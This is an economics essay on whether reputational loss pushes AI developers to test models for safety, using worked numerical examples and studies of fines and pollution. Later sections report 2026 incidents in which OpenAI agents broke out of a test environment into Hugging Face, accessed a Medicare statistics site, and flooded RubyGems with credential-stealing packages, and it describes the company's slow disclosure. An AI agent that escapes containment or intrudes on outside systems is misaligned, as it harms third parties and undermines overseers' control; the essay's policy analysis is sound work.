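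Suppose extra training would cost the developer $6 million and save ten travel agencies $1 million each in accident costs. The total gain of $10 million exceeds the cost, so the training is worth doing. But the developer has to pay for it before negotiating the fees. If each agency then keeps half of its gain, the developer collects only $5 million and would lose $1 million, so it skips the training. All ten agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for the training in advance, but in the model each negotiates only for itself.

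Competition, by contrast, pushes each agency to spend more on safety than would be best for the agencies as a group, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. If there are enough agencies, the developer may do all the training itself, because one round makes the model safer for everyone. But fierce competition can lower total spending on safety, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

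In the base case, a traced failure costs the developer $10 billion in lost business. If its business customers bore that loss instead, and recovered half of it by paying the developer lower fees, the bond would be worth $50 million and the developer would skip the tests.

Tsoy's assumption that nobody blames the developer directly is probably too pessimistic for a conspicuous failure. Aircraft makers, like AI developers, sell to companies that deal with the public. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) found that aircraft makers lost an average of $21.3 million in share value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits did not explain all of the loss. But investigators examine air crashes, so airlines can usually learn whether the aircraft was at fault. A travel agency whose chatbot fails may not be able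 to tell whether the model was unsafe or its own instructions were careless.

The model also has only one developer, so the agencies can't switch to a safer one. And because it leaves out catastrophes, it can't show whether business customers would pay a developer to test for them.

### When buyers blame the whole industry

After a serious failure, customers may decide that the developer was careless, or that AI in general is dangerous. The developer has much more to lose if customers decide it was careless.

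Suppose the invented developer is one of five equal firms, and a failure destroys $10 billion of the industry's future profits. If customers blame only the developer responsible, it loses all $10 billion and the bond is worth $100 million. If they blame all five firms equally, it loses $2 billion and the bond is worth $20 million. In that case the developer skips the tests, and its rivals bear four-fifths of the loss when a failure comes to light. If customers instead moved $10 billion of business to the other four firms, the industry would lose nothing, but the developer would have as strong a reason to test as if that business had disappeared.

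Shared blame also means that each developer loses business when its rivals' releases fail. If the other four skip their tests, and each has a 3% chance of a serious failure, a developer can expect to lose $120 million from their releases, however careful it is. It would gain from a rule that made everyone test, even though it wouldn't test voluntarily.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Companies put almost anything that might hurt investors into a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers such industry-wide damage possible, but not that it is likely.

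After US regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and his co-authors found that other German carmakers also lost US sales, mainly because the scandal had hurt the reputation of German cars in general. Buyers may group frontier AI developers together just as easily, since there are few of them and they build their systems in similar ways.

The finance study hints at how blame might spread across an industry after an AI incident. Durongkadej and colleagues found that AI incidents lowered share values across the financial industry by 0.13% over three days. That loss is tiny for any one firm, but it would total $1.3 billion in an industry worth $1 trillion. The estimate is based on the same five firms as their 21% figure, so it is no more reliable.

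### Switching costs and large customers

A customer that has lost confidence in a developer may still find it too expensive to leave. Suppose moving to another model would cost a bank $3 million, because it would need to rewrite its software, retrain its staff and repeat its own checks. After a failure, the bank expects accidents with its current model to cost $500,000 a year more than accidents with a rival's. Over five years, that extra cost has a present value of about $1.9 million, which is less than the cost of moving, so the bank stays. It would leave if it expected the extra cost to be twice as high.

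Switching costs don't necessarily weaken the bond, however, because they also protect the developer from rivals in ordinary times. Suppose they halve *L* from 20% to 10%, but also halve the yearly chance of displacement from 10% to 5%. *V* rises from $50 billion to about $67 billion, and the bond is worth $67 million, a third less than in the base case but still enough to make testing worthwhile. If switching costs cut *L* to 5% and *V* stayed at $67 billion, the bond would be worth $33 million and the developer would skip the tests.

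A customer that pays by use can also cut its spending without leaving. A bank worried about the model could keep using it to draft letters but stop using it for payments. Customers who haven't yet chosen a developer can avoid this one without any switching costs. If a company expects most of its profit to come from growth, customers who never sign up may account for more of *L* than those who leave.

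Large business customers are the most likely to pay for safety. They have specialists who can check a model before buying it, and they can write safety requirements into the contract. They also have bargaining power. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic relies on a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue. If two customers supplied a fifth of the invented developer's profit, losing them would be enough to bring *L* to 20%.

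Anthropic emphasises safety when selling to businesses, which suggests it thinks they care about it. But a company can advertise safety without charging more for it, and customers who say they value safety may still choose the most capable model. A bank might pay for evidence that an AI agent won't leak its records, and an independent audit might help the developer win the contract. The bank has little reason, though, to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly hurt other people.

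A board can check how much safety matters to the company's customers. The sales staff should know how often buyers have asked for test results and whether the company has ever lost a contract because of them. The board can also read the largest contracts to see whether a customer can leave after a safety failure or has to keep paying until the term ends.

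## Allowing for harm that is not noticed or not traced

Customers punish a developer only for failures they hear about. The base case assumes that people notice half of all serious failures and trace them to the developer, so *d* is 0.5 and the bond is worth $100 million. If people noticed and traced only one failure in ten, the average failure would cost the developer $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and its expected loss from skipping the tests would fall to $20 million. The developer would then skip them, because it gains $60 million by doing so. Testing pays only if *d* is at least 0.3.

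### What the detection probability consists of

Few people could say offhand whether a developer's *d* is nearer 0.1 or 0.5, but four narrower questions are easier to answer: whether buyers can see if the developer ran its tests, whether anyone notices the harm, whether investigators can trace it to one model, and whether all this happens while the developer still has profits to lose.

Buyers who could see the testing itself could respond to skipped tests without waiting for a failure. If they had a 5% chance of discovering skipped tests, and discovery cost the developer 5% of its future profits, the expected loss would be $125 million. That is more than the whole bond in the base case, because the developer would face this expected loss even if the model never failed. But buyers mostly see what the developer chooses to publish. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that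 simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A bank may therefore read that a model stayed below a danger threshold without learning by how much.

If outsiders cannot see whether a developer ran its safety tests, skipping them can reduce its future revenue only if someone notices the harm. Noticing is hard when a model gives slightly worse advice to millions of people. The Medical Republic's *ChatGPT Health rolls out in Australia* cites an OpenAI report that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. If a new model raised the chance that such a conversation leads to a dangerously late diagnosis from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, it would harm 4,000 more people every day. A researcher would have to follow about 1.6 million users of the old model and as many of the new one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Patients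 could not detect it themselves, because they would not know what the old model would have told them.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. The misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but even there the report found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

Harm that is noticed may still be hard to trace to one company. A criminal might use one company's model to write convincing emails, a second company's to find a weakness in a hospital's software, and an open-weight model to write the malicious code. The hospital would notice the attack, but each company's records would show only part of it, and each could argue that the criminal would have managed without its model. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, more than one model took part in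 the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI owned the ones LawAI names, so the use of several models did not hide who was responsible.

Some harm is discovered too late to cost the developer much. It could take years to learn whether daily conversations with a chatbot affect how teenagers develop, and by then the model will be long off sale. If a failure is discovered after five years, a rival may already have displaced the developer, and the developer gives less weight to a loss that far off anyway. In the running example, these two effects reduce a $10 billion loss to $3.7 billion, and the bond from $100 million to $37 million. A delay of about two and a half years is enough to make skipping the tests worthwhile.

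The last three answers multiply together to give an effective *d*. The percentages below are invented, and each row assumes that all the developer's serious failures are of one kind:

| Failure | Noticed | Traced | Loss remaining after delay | Effective *d* | Expected loss from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a customer's records | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | $180 million |
| Attack using several models | 90% | 20% | 80% | 0.14 | $29 million |
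| Slightly worse health advice | 20% | 50% | 40% | 0.04 | $8 million |

A developer that cared only about future revenue would test for the deleted records and skip the tests for the other two kinds of failure. An analyst should estimate a separate *d* for each kind, because a single *d* for the whole company doesn't show this difference.

### Why regular customers do not solve the problem

Repeat business keeps a seller honest only when customers learn from each purchase, which they don't do with credence goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term and gives the removal of an appendix as one example. The operation helps only if the appendix was diseased, and the patient has to rely on the surgeon to know whether it was.

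Darby and Karni were mainly interested in repairs, where the same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. Suppose a mechanic can make $200 by replacing a part that didn't need replacing. A regular customer is worth $1,000 to him in future profit, so he wouldn't cheat her if she were sure to find out. But the car runs well with the new part, so she keeps coming back unless she pays another mechanic to check and learns she was cheated. If she checks one time in ten, cheating costs him an average of $100 in future profit and still earns him $200. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer still worries about the repair after paying the bill.

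A software company could use a developer's AI models every day for ten years and get good code from them without learning anything about dangers such as the models helping someone make a pathogen. If anything, the company is more satisfied when the developer skips the biology tests, because the new model arrives sooner.

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and a co-author, reports a laboratory experiment on markets of this kind. Letting sellers build a reputation improved their treatment of buyers only a little, while making them liable for inadequate service improved it a lot. The players were strangers trading for small sums, so the result is only suggestive for companies worth a trillion dollars, but it fits the theory.

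*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) shows, however, that buyers can sometimes work out a seller's incentives from market data such as prices and market shares, and that honest selling can then survive. A driver who can't judge a repair can still see that a mechanic with a queue of customers has little need to invent work. Similarly, an AI customer could ask how close the developer's rivals are and whether its executives' bonuses depend on the launch date. This helps a customer that fears for its own records, but it helps much less with the pathogen, because a customer that concludes the developer has probably skipped the biology tests still gets the same good code.

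### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Testing also produces a record, which a regulator may require the developer to disclose. After a disaster, a court may treat that record as proof that the developer knew of the danger. In the base case the developer is $40 million better off testing, but a tested model still has a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the test records would add more than $4 billion to the cost of that failure, the developer would be better off not testing. With a *d* of 0.35, the advantage of testing is only $10 million, and an extra $1 billion in the cost of a failure would cancel it.

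Laws that force companies to publish their test results can make this worse by discouraging testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, show that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose", and call the result paradoxical.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, buyers value it at $100 if it is good and $20 if it is bad, and a test costs the seller $5. When disclosure is voluntary and a seller publishes nothing, buyers assume the result was bad and offer $20, because the seller could easily have tested the product and would have published a good result. If the seller tests, it can show a good result and charge $100 half the time, and it gets $20 the other half. It therefore does better to test, since it averages $55 after the cost of the test, compared with $20 if it doesn't test.

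Now suppose the law requires every seller that tests to publish the result. Buyers then know that a seller who publishes nothing hasn't tested, so they offer $60, the average value. Testing would still bring in only $55, so the seller doesn't test.

The argument assumes that buyers know the seller is able to test but not whether it has, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. It also assumes that the seller can't forge a result or, under the mandatory rule, hide one. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) relax the assumption about silence. In their model, buyers don't assume the worst when a firm stays silent under a voluntary rule, because some silent firms don't know how risky their products are. They still find that information about risk is worth less to a firm that must disclose it, because the firm can't keep bad news to itself.

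The example also assumes that a test reveals quality without improving it. If the seller could repair a bad product for $30, testing would bring in an average of $80, and the seller would test under either rule. AI developers often can repair what they find, so the paradox is less of a worry for faults that customers care about. For dangers that customers don't care about, the price hardly depends on the test result, so neither rule gives the developer much reason to test.

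California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers an incentive to stay ignorant. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they choose to carry out of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. It wants the state to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage "willful blindness".

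Ignorance may be a poor defence in court. Negligence generally depends on what a careful company would have done, so a court could hold a developer liable for failing to run tests that a careful developer would have run. Suppose a court would add $1 billion to the damages whether the developer had found warning signs in testing or hadn't tested. If the untested model fails 3% of the time and the tested one 1%, the extra damages would cost the developer $30 million on average if it skipped the tests and $10 million if it ran them, which favours testing. However, courts may treat the developer that tested more harshly. A jury can easily understand an email in which an engineer warns of a danger, whereas deciding which tests a careful AI developer would have run takes experts, who may disagree.

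### How the Medicare breach came to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament that November. OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site. It read public and non-public files there on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

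The government's systems didn't detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official inquiry would look into why. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

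The company told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he announced it a few days later.

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the delay from the breach to the email. OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done for up to 55 of those days, but it did know for at least the last 29. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed that last part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". On 16 September OpenAI also published six reports on other misbehaving models, and none appeared to mention Medicare. Tom's Hardware suggests this may be innocent, because OpenAI's new reporting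 framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a slower track for security reasons.

The breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's own search. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but *d* therefore depended on the company's willingness to look, and it looked because a more conspicuous attack had already embarrassed it.

### How outsiders traced the RubyGems attack

The RubyGems attack came to light in the opposite way. RubyGems is a public service where programmers share packages of Ruby code. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) report in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to it on 11 and 12 May 2026. The agents used some of the packages to fetch public information from British local government websites, and tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days.

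Everyone involved noticed this attack immediately, but for four months nobody outside OpenAI could say publicly who was behind it. Security companies named the campaign and wondered what it was for. Kitts and his co-authors, of the non-profit Nightingale Collective, then traced it using only the packages. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. A detection program classified the samples they checked as entirely AI-written. The agents had also fetched files by the same methods as a group of agents that had taken over a German-language wiki, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that group as its own. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary on the findings, the programmer Willison (2026) considers the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing evidence.

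OpenAI confirmed the incident when the researchers published their report on 11 September. It said that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for benign tasks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempted thefts had succeeded, and said that it couldn't determine from its own investigation whether AI agents had been responsible. The agents had left their developer's initials in their work, which helped the researchers trace them, but a criminal using the same model would be unlikely to do so.

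Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible. Willison suggests that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and decided not to get in touch. He thinks both are bad, and they have different implications for *d*. If OpenAI couldn't find the attack, even a developer that keeps full records of its agents may miss what they do. If it knew, the records are good enough, but outsiders can't count on the developer to disclose what is in them.

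According to LawAI, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office but did not report the RubyGems incident, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but it defines them by outcomes such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, which may not cover a computer attack that does no physical damage. It is also unclear how far the duty applies to models that a developer uses only internally.

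In both cases agents misbehaved while OpenAI was training or evaluating them, so neither shows what happens when a developer skips tests and releases a dangerous model. OpenAI should have been able to detect the misbehavior more easily than it could after a release, because it was running the agents itself and could search its own logs. But both incidents did fairly little damage, and more people would investigate one that killed somebody.

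### What makes detection likelier

Employees can reveal which tests the company skipped, which nobody else sees. The eight people who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shortened testing did so while customers were still happily using the models. Such a leak can lose a developer business even if its models never fail. If skipping the tests carried the 5% chance of exposure from the earlier example, and customers cared enough to cut the developer's future profits by 5%, the risk of a leak alone would outweigh the $60 million gain.

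Journalists and parliaments help establish who knew what and when. The Wall Street Journal first reported the RubyGems story, ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to the Australian agency, and a senator's request led the government to release nearly 100 pages of correspondence. These disclosures came after somebody had already found the incident, so they probably increase *L*, the share of business lost, more than they increase *d*.

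One discovery can also lead to others. Suppose a developer has ten hidden incidents, each with a 10% chance of coming to light on its own. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If that discovery forces the company to search its records and publish everything it finds, each of the ten has a 65% chance of exposure. Something like this happened when the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that Anthropic, by its own account, reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack and found no sign of similar breaches of Australian government websites.

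OpenAI has since made bigger promises. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". It has acted on this at least once, by telling the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, monitors models for unauthorised internet use during training, and supports mandatory incident reporting. But OpenAI made these changes while a government was investigating it, and a developer that is not under investigation has less reason to copy them.

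It is hard to put a number on any of this because nobody can count the incidents that stay hidden. Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and checking what share of a second catch is tagged. Suppose a developer's review finds 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which 5 are also on the developer's list. The review found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it found half of all incidents, there were about 40, and neither search found about 15 of them. The true figure is probably higher, since both searches will tend to find the most conspicuous cases.

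However, an estimate from computer attacks shouldn't be applied to other harms, which may leave less evidence. The RubyGems agents left thousands of files on a public server, where anyone could examine them months later. A patient who put off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's advice leaves no such record, and a novice who learned from a model how to grow a pathogen has good reason to delete the conversation.

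## Allowing for harm to people who are not customers

A factory that makes good heaters but poisons the river beside it can keep all its customers. Their heaters work as well as before, and the pollution gives them no reason to expect worse heaters next year. The heater seller in the earlier example stayed honest because buyers would leave if it cheated them, but this factory has not cheated its buyers.

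An AI developer can also keep its customers after its model harms someone else. Suppose a model is worth $200,000 a year more to a law firm than the best alternative, and a criminal uses the same model to shut down a hospital. The partners may be appalled, but switching would cost the firm $200,000 a year, barely affect a developer with $30 billion in revenue, and do nothing for the hospital. Customers might change the developer's behavior if they all left together, but each controls only its own account.

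Customers have a selfish reason to leave after an attack on someone else if the attack is evidence about their own risk. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers might also break into a customer's, so customers may see that kind of failure as a threat to themselves. They learn much less about their own safety if the model helps a novice make a pathogen.

### Fines for British financial firms

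Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how much reputation a financial firm loses when the public learns of its misconduct. They used announcements by British regulators, who between 2001 and early 2011 disclosed an investigation only once it was over and published any fine and compensation at the same time. Investors almost never sued afterwards. In the United States, news of an investigation, a verdict, a penalty and a lawsuit may come out over several years.

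Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements by the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange, of which only 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They kept 40 of those 83, dropping 28 because the news had come out earlier, seven because the regulator hadn't said how much compensation the firm would pay, and eight because the firm had changed owners or had other news that week.

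In 26 of these cases the firm had wronged its customers or investors. For example, a Lloyds subsidiary had to pay a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for mis-selling policies meant to pay off mortgages. In the other 14, the firm had wronged people who didn't deal with it. The Royal Bank of Scotland paid £750,000 for weak checks against money laundering, and Deutsche Bank paid £6.4 million for trades that moved another company's share price.

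Armour and colleagues ran an event study over three days around each announcement, then subtracted the fine and compensation from the fall in the firm's value. They treated the rest as lost reputation:

| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors harmed | Other people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
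| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The gain in the last column is not statistically significant. It may be chance, or investors may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't found something worse.

Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues put the average reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine. Firms lost 1.41% of their value in reputation and paid 0.15% in fines. If compensation counts as part of the penalty, the ratio falls to about five. Among firms that had harmed customers or investors, the reputational loss was about 18 times the fine, or seven times the fine and compensation together.

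Armour and colleagues found that the share-price losses were no larger when the misconduct had clearly been profitable. This counts against another explanation for the losses, which is that a firm made to stop mis-selling policies loses the profit it made that way. Its shares would then fall even if nobody thought less of it.

The finding of no loss at all is less certain because it depends on 14 cases, so a true loss of 1% would not be surprising. Most of the misconduct was also mundane, such as failing to report share trades properly, and none of it caused any deaths. When Armour and colleagues added back 40 of the cases they had dropped, they still found no loss for harm to outsiders, but the fall in share value for harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32%.

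*Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, the three researchers' short VoxEU article on their study, concludes that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders, because the loss of reputation then adds nothing to the fine.

### Pollution

Pollution is closer to the harm that people fear from AI, since it can injure people who are not the company's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant share value when they broke environmental law. The losses were about the size of the legal penalties, and companies facing larger penalties lost more, so most of the loss came from legal penalties and little came from customers' reactions.

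*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study by Karpoff and colleagues of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Companies' shares fell 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. After excluding cases that the press reported only once they had been settled, Karpoff and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that part was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their earlier work on fraud, where the victims do business with the company, they attributed over 90% of the loss to reputation.

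Neither the type of harm nor the cost of cleaning it up made a clear difference to the loss. A company that did expensive damage but could expect a small fine therefore had little to fear from its shareholders. Mirova notes that the data end before social media and mandatory sustainability reports, either of which may have made customers and investors less forgiving. The cases also came from a single newspaper, which would tend to report the most newsworthy ones.

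### What this does to the bond

In the base case, a traced failure costs the developer 20% of its $50 billion in future profits. Suppose that a failure that hurts only outsiders costs it 2%. This is higher than the British evidence suggests, to allow for failures much worse than a late report of a share trade. A traced failure then costs $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and the bond falls from $100 million to $10 million. The developer gains $60 million by skipping the tests, which is more than the bond, so it skips them. Testing would pay only if future profits exceeded $300 billion.

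Some safety tests look for failures that would harm customers and others look for failures that would harm outsiders, so a developer can run some and skip the rest. Suppose half of a developer's tests protect customers and half protect outsiders. Each half costs $30 million, including delay, and lowers the chance of a serious failure by 1 percentage point. The developer runs the tests that protect customers because they save it an expected $50 million, but it skips the others because they save it an expected $5 million. If an investor asked whether it tests its models, the developer could still truthfully say that it spends $30 million on testing every release.

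### Boycotts, resignations and new laws

Customers, employees and governments sometimes punish a company for harming others. For testing to be profitable again in the example, these reactions would have to raise the loss from 2% of future profits to 12%, or another $5 billion.

A boycott is easiest for individual subscribers, who can switch chatbots in minutes. If they supply a fifth of the developer's profit and one in ten cancels for good, the developer loses $1 billion. Business customers are harder to persuade, because leaving costs them more and few people know which model their bank uses.

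Employees also deal with the company, and they may not want to work for one they are ashamed of. A developer that pays its researchers $2 billion a year and has to offer 10% more to keep them spends an extra $200 million a year, which is another $1 billion in present value. Resignations might cost more than that if a whole team left for a rival. But the people who care most about safety may be the first to go, and then nobody would be left to insist on the next test.

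A government could ban sales of the model. If the country supplied 15% of the developer's profit and the ban lasted two years, the developer would lose about $2.5 billion. Together, the boycott, the pay rises and the ban would raise the loss to 11% of future profits and the bond to $55 million, which is still slightly less than the developer would gain by skipping the tests.

### The ceiling on the bond

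A company can't lose more than it has. If a failure did $1 trillion of harm and drove away every customer, the developer would lose $50 billion of future profits, equal to 5% of the harm. The reputational bond can't make the developer take the other 95% into account.

This matters most for unlikely disasters. Suppose that a test would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The test is worth $1 billion to society, but at most $50 million to the developer, even if everyone were certain to trace the disaster to it. The developer would skip the test to gain $60 million. (It also has $25 billion in cash and chips. If a court would take those as well, the test would be worth $75 million, and the developer would run it.)

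Beyond the ceiling, the developer has no financial reason to care how bad a disaster is. It loses the same $50 billion whether the harm comes to $100 billion or $5 trillion. If it has time for only one more test, it will choose the one that most reduces its risk of ruin, even when another would prevent a much larger disaster that is slightly less likely.

A more valuable company has a higher ceiling on what it can lose. Anthropic's future profits, estimated at $1.4 trillion, exceed the harm in the example, so the ceiling alone wouldn't stop Anthropic from taking all of that harm into account. But Anthropic would lose all of those profits only if every customer left. If a failure that hurt non-customers cost it 2% of its future profits, it would lose $28 billion, less than 3% of the harm.

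One reply is that the people who own and run AI companies would also suffer in a global catastrophe, as would their families, and their money would be of little use. This is a serious point, because people may value their own lives at far more than their share of the profits. If 5,000 employees each valued avoiding the disaster at $20 million, that would add $100 billion to what the company has to lose. The test in the example would then be worth $150 million to the company and its staff, but only if managers counted the staff's losses as their own.

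The reply works only for disasters that would reach those people. An attack on a hospital or a pathogen that spreads in one distant region would probably spare them. Even in a global catastrophe, they would bear a tiny part of the total harm. They may also believe that a rival will cause the disaster anyway, so their own caution would gain them little, or they may not believe that their model is dangerous. And an executive who does fear for his life still has to weigh a very small reduction in that risk against a certain bonus.

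### Releasing to a few people first

A developer can learn how its model affects the public by releasing it to a small part of the public. Sam Altman said in a 2025 interview that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately was to "ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him and models when a developer will begin with a limited release and when society would want it to.

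Their model has two periods and one developer. In the first period, the developer releases its AI to everyone or to a limited group. The larger the group, the better the chance of learning how harmful the AI is, up to a size at which learning this is certain. In the second, the developer either releases the AI to everyone or withdraws it.

Let *u* be what a user will pay, and *h* the harm that each extra user is expected to do to each person in a population of *N*. The developer's own exposure to the harm is *χ*, which is 1 if it suffers as much as one ordinary person and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. The developer skips the limited release if

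*u* ≥ *χh*

whereas society would want it to skip the limited release only if

*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*h*

The difference can be large. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and each user of an AI will pay $100. There is an 80% chance that the AI is harmless and a 20% chance that each user costs every person in the town $1. The average harm per user is about $200, more than the user will pay, so society shouldn't release the AI to everyone yet. Suppose also that a trial with 50 people would show whether the AI is harmful. The trial has an expected cost of $5,000, net of its benefits to users, but it is well worth holding because it gives society an 80% chance of a harmless AI worth $100,000 in the second period.

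The developer gains nothing from holding the trial. It collects $100 from each user and expects to bear only 20 cents of the harm, so it sells to everyone at once. Even if it learned that the AI was harmful, it would lose only $1 per user and would keep selling. A reputational bond works like a higher *χ*, because it makes the developer bear some of the harm it would otherwise ignore. In this town, the developer would hold a trial only if it had to bear at least half of the expected harm.

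Economists usually recommend taxing harm, so that whoever causes it pays for it. If the developer had to pay for all the damage afterwards and agreed that the chance of harm was 20%, it would expect to pay $200 for each $100 sale and would hold the trial. If it thought the chance was only 5%, it would expect to pay $50 and would sell to everyone. As with the managers who underestimated the effect of testing, a penalty that depends on harm does little to deter a developer that thinks harm is unlikely.

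The regulator could instead charge $200 for each user in advance. This stops the developer from selling to everyone at once, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that the developer may still choose a trial of the wrong size. An optimistic developer is more confident than the regulator that the trial will clear the AI for full release, so it values the trial more and will pay to include more people than necessary. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more and pessimists less, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist, and the regulator could not check. A single rate for all developers would be right only on average.

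Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of people in the trial and decide afterwards whether to allow a full release. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk, so the developer's beliefs don't matter. Unlike a tax on damage, the rule also works when the harm exceeds what the developer could pay.

They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that developers hold such trials voluntarily. In their model, a developer does so only if it expects to bear enough of the harm itself.

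The recommendation assumes that the regulator's view of the risk is the right one to act on, and the model includes no rival developer that might get ahead during the trial. The recommendation also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for misinformation or everyday fraud but not for a pathogen, because one of the 50 users could be enough to cause the disaster. The developer would have to look for that danger before giving anyone access.

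### The attack on Hugging Face

Testing can harm outsiders even before a limited release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents could solve a cybersecurity puzzle. According to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*, the agents got stuck and broke out of OpenAI's systems to look for the solution at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. They got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July using stolen credentials and weaknesses in its software. They took more than 17,000 actions and searched the company's data, but didn't find the solution.

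Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, and OpenAI had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment.

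Hugging Face, the victim, had little business to withdraw from OpenAI. It distributes models that people can use instead of OpenAI's, so it was probably never going to be an important customer. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

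Delangue also said he didn't want to sue. In an interview summarised in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he explained that his company has about 200 employees and neither the money nor the wish to spend years in court against a leading AI developer. Hugging Face, the victim, also had no business that it could take away from OpenAI. At the time, in early August, no criminal investigation of OpenAI was publicly known.

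Even if OpenAI had paid the full $100 million, the prospect of such a payment would have done little to deter a developer from skipping tests. The hypothetical developer would have to pay only if someone traced the failure to it, so the possibility of paying would raise its expected loss from skipping tests by just $1 million.

Delangue had other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. He led a march in San Francisco in support of open models, and his company met lawmakers in Washington. In the two weeks after the attack, the amount of data people uploaded to Hugging Face rose by 58%, according to a chart he posted. If some of those people were switching from OpenAI's products to open models, OpenAI did lose business because of the attack, but uploads are a poor measure of that. A hospital or town council would have found it much harder than Delangue did to attract attention.

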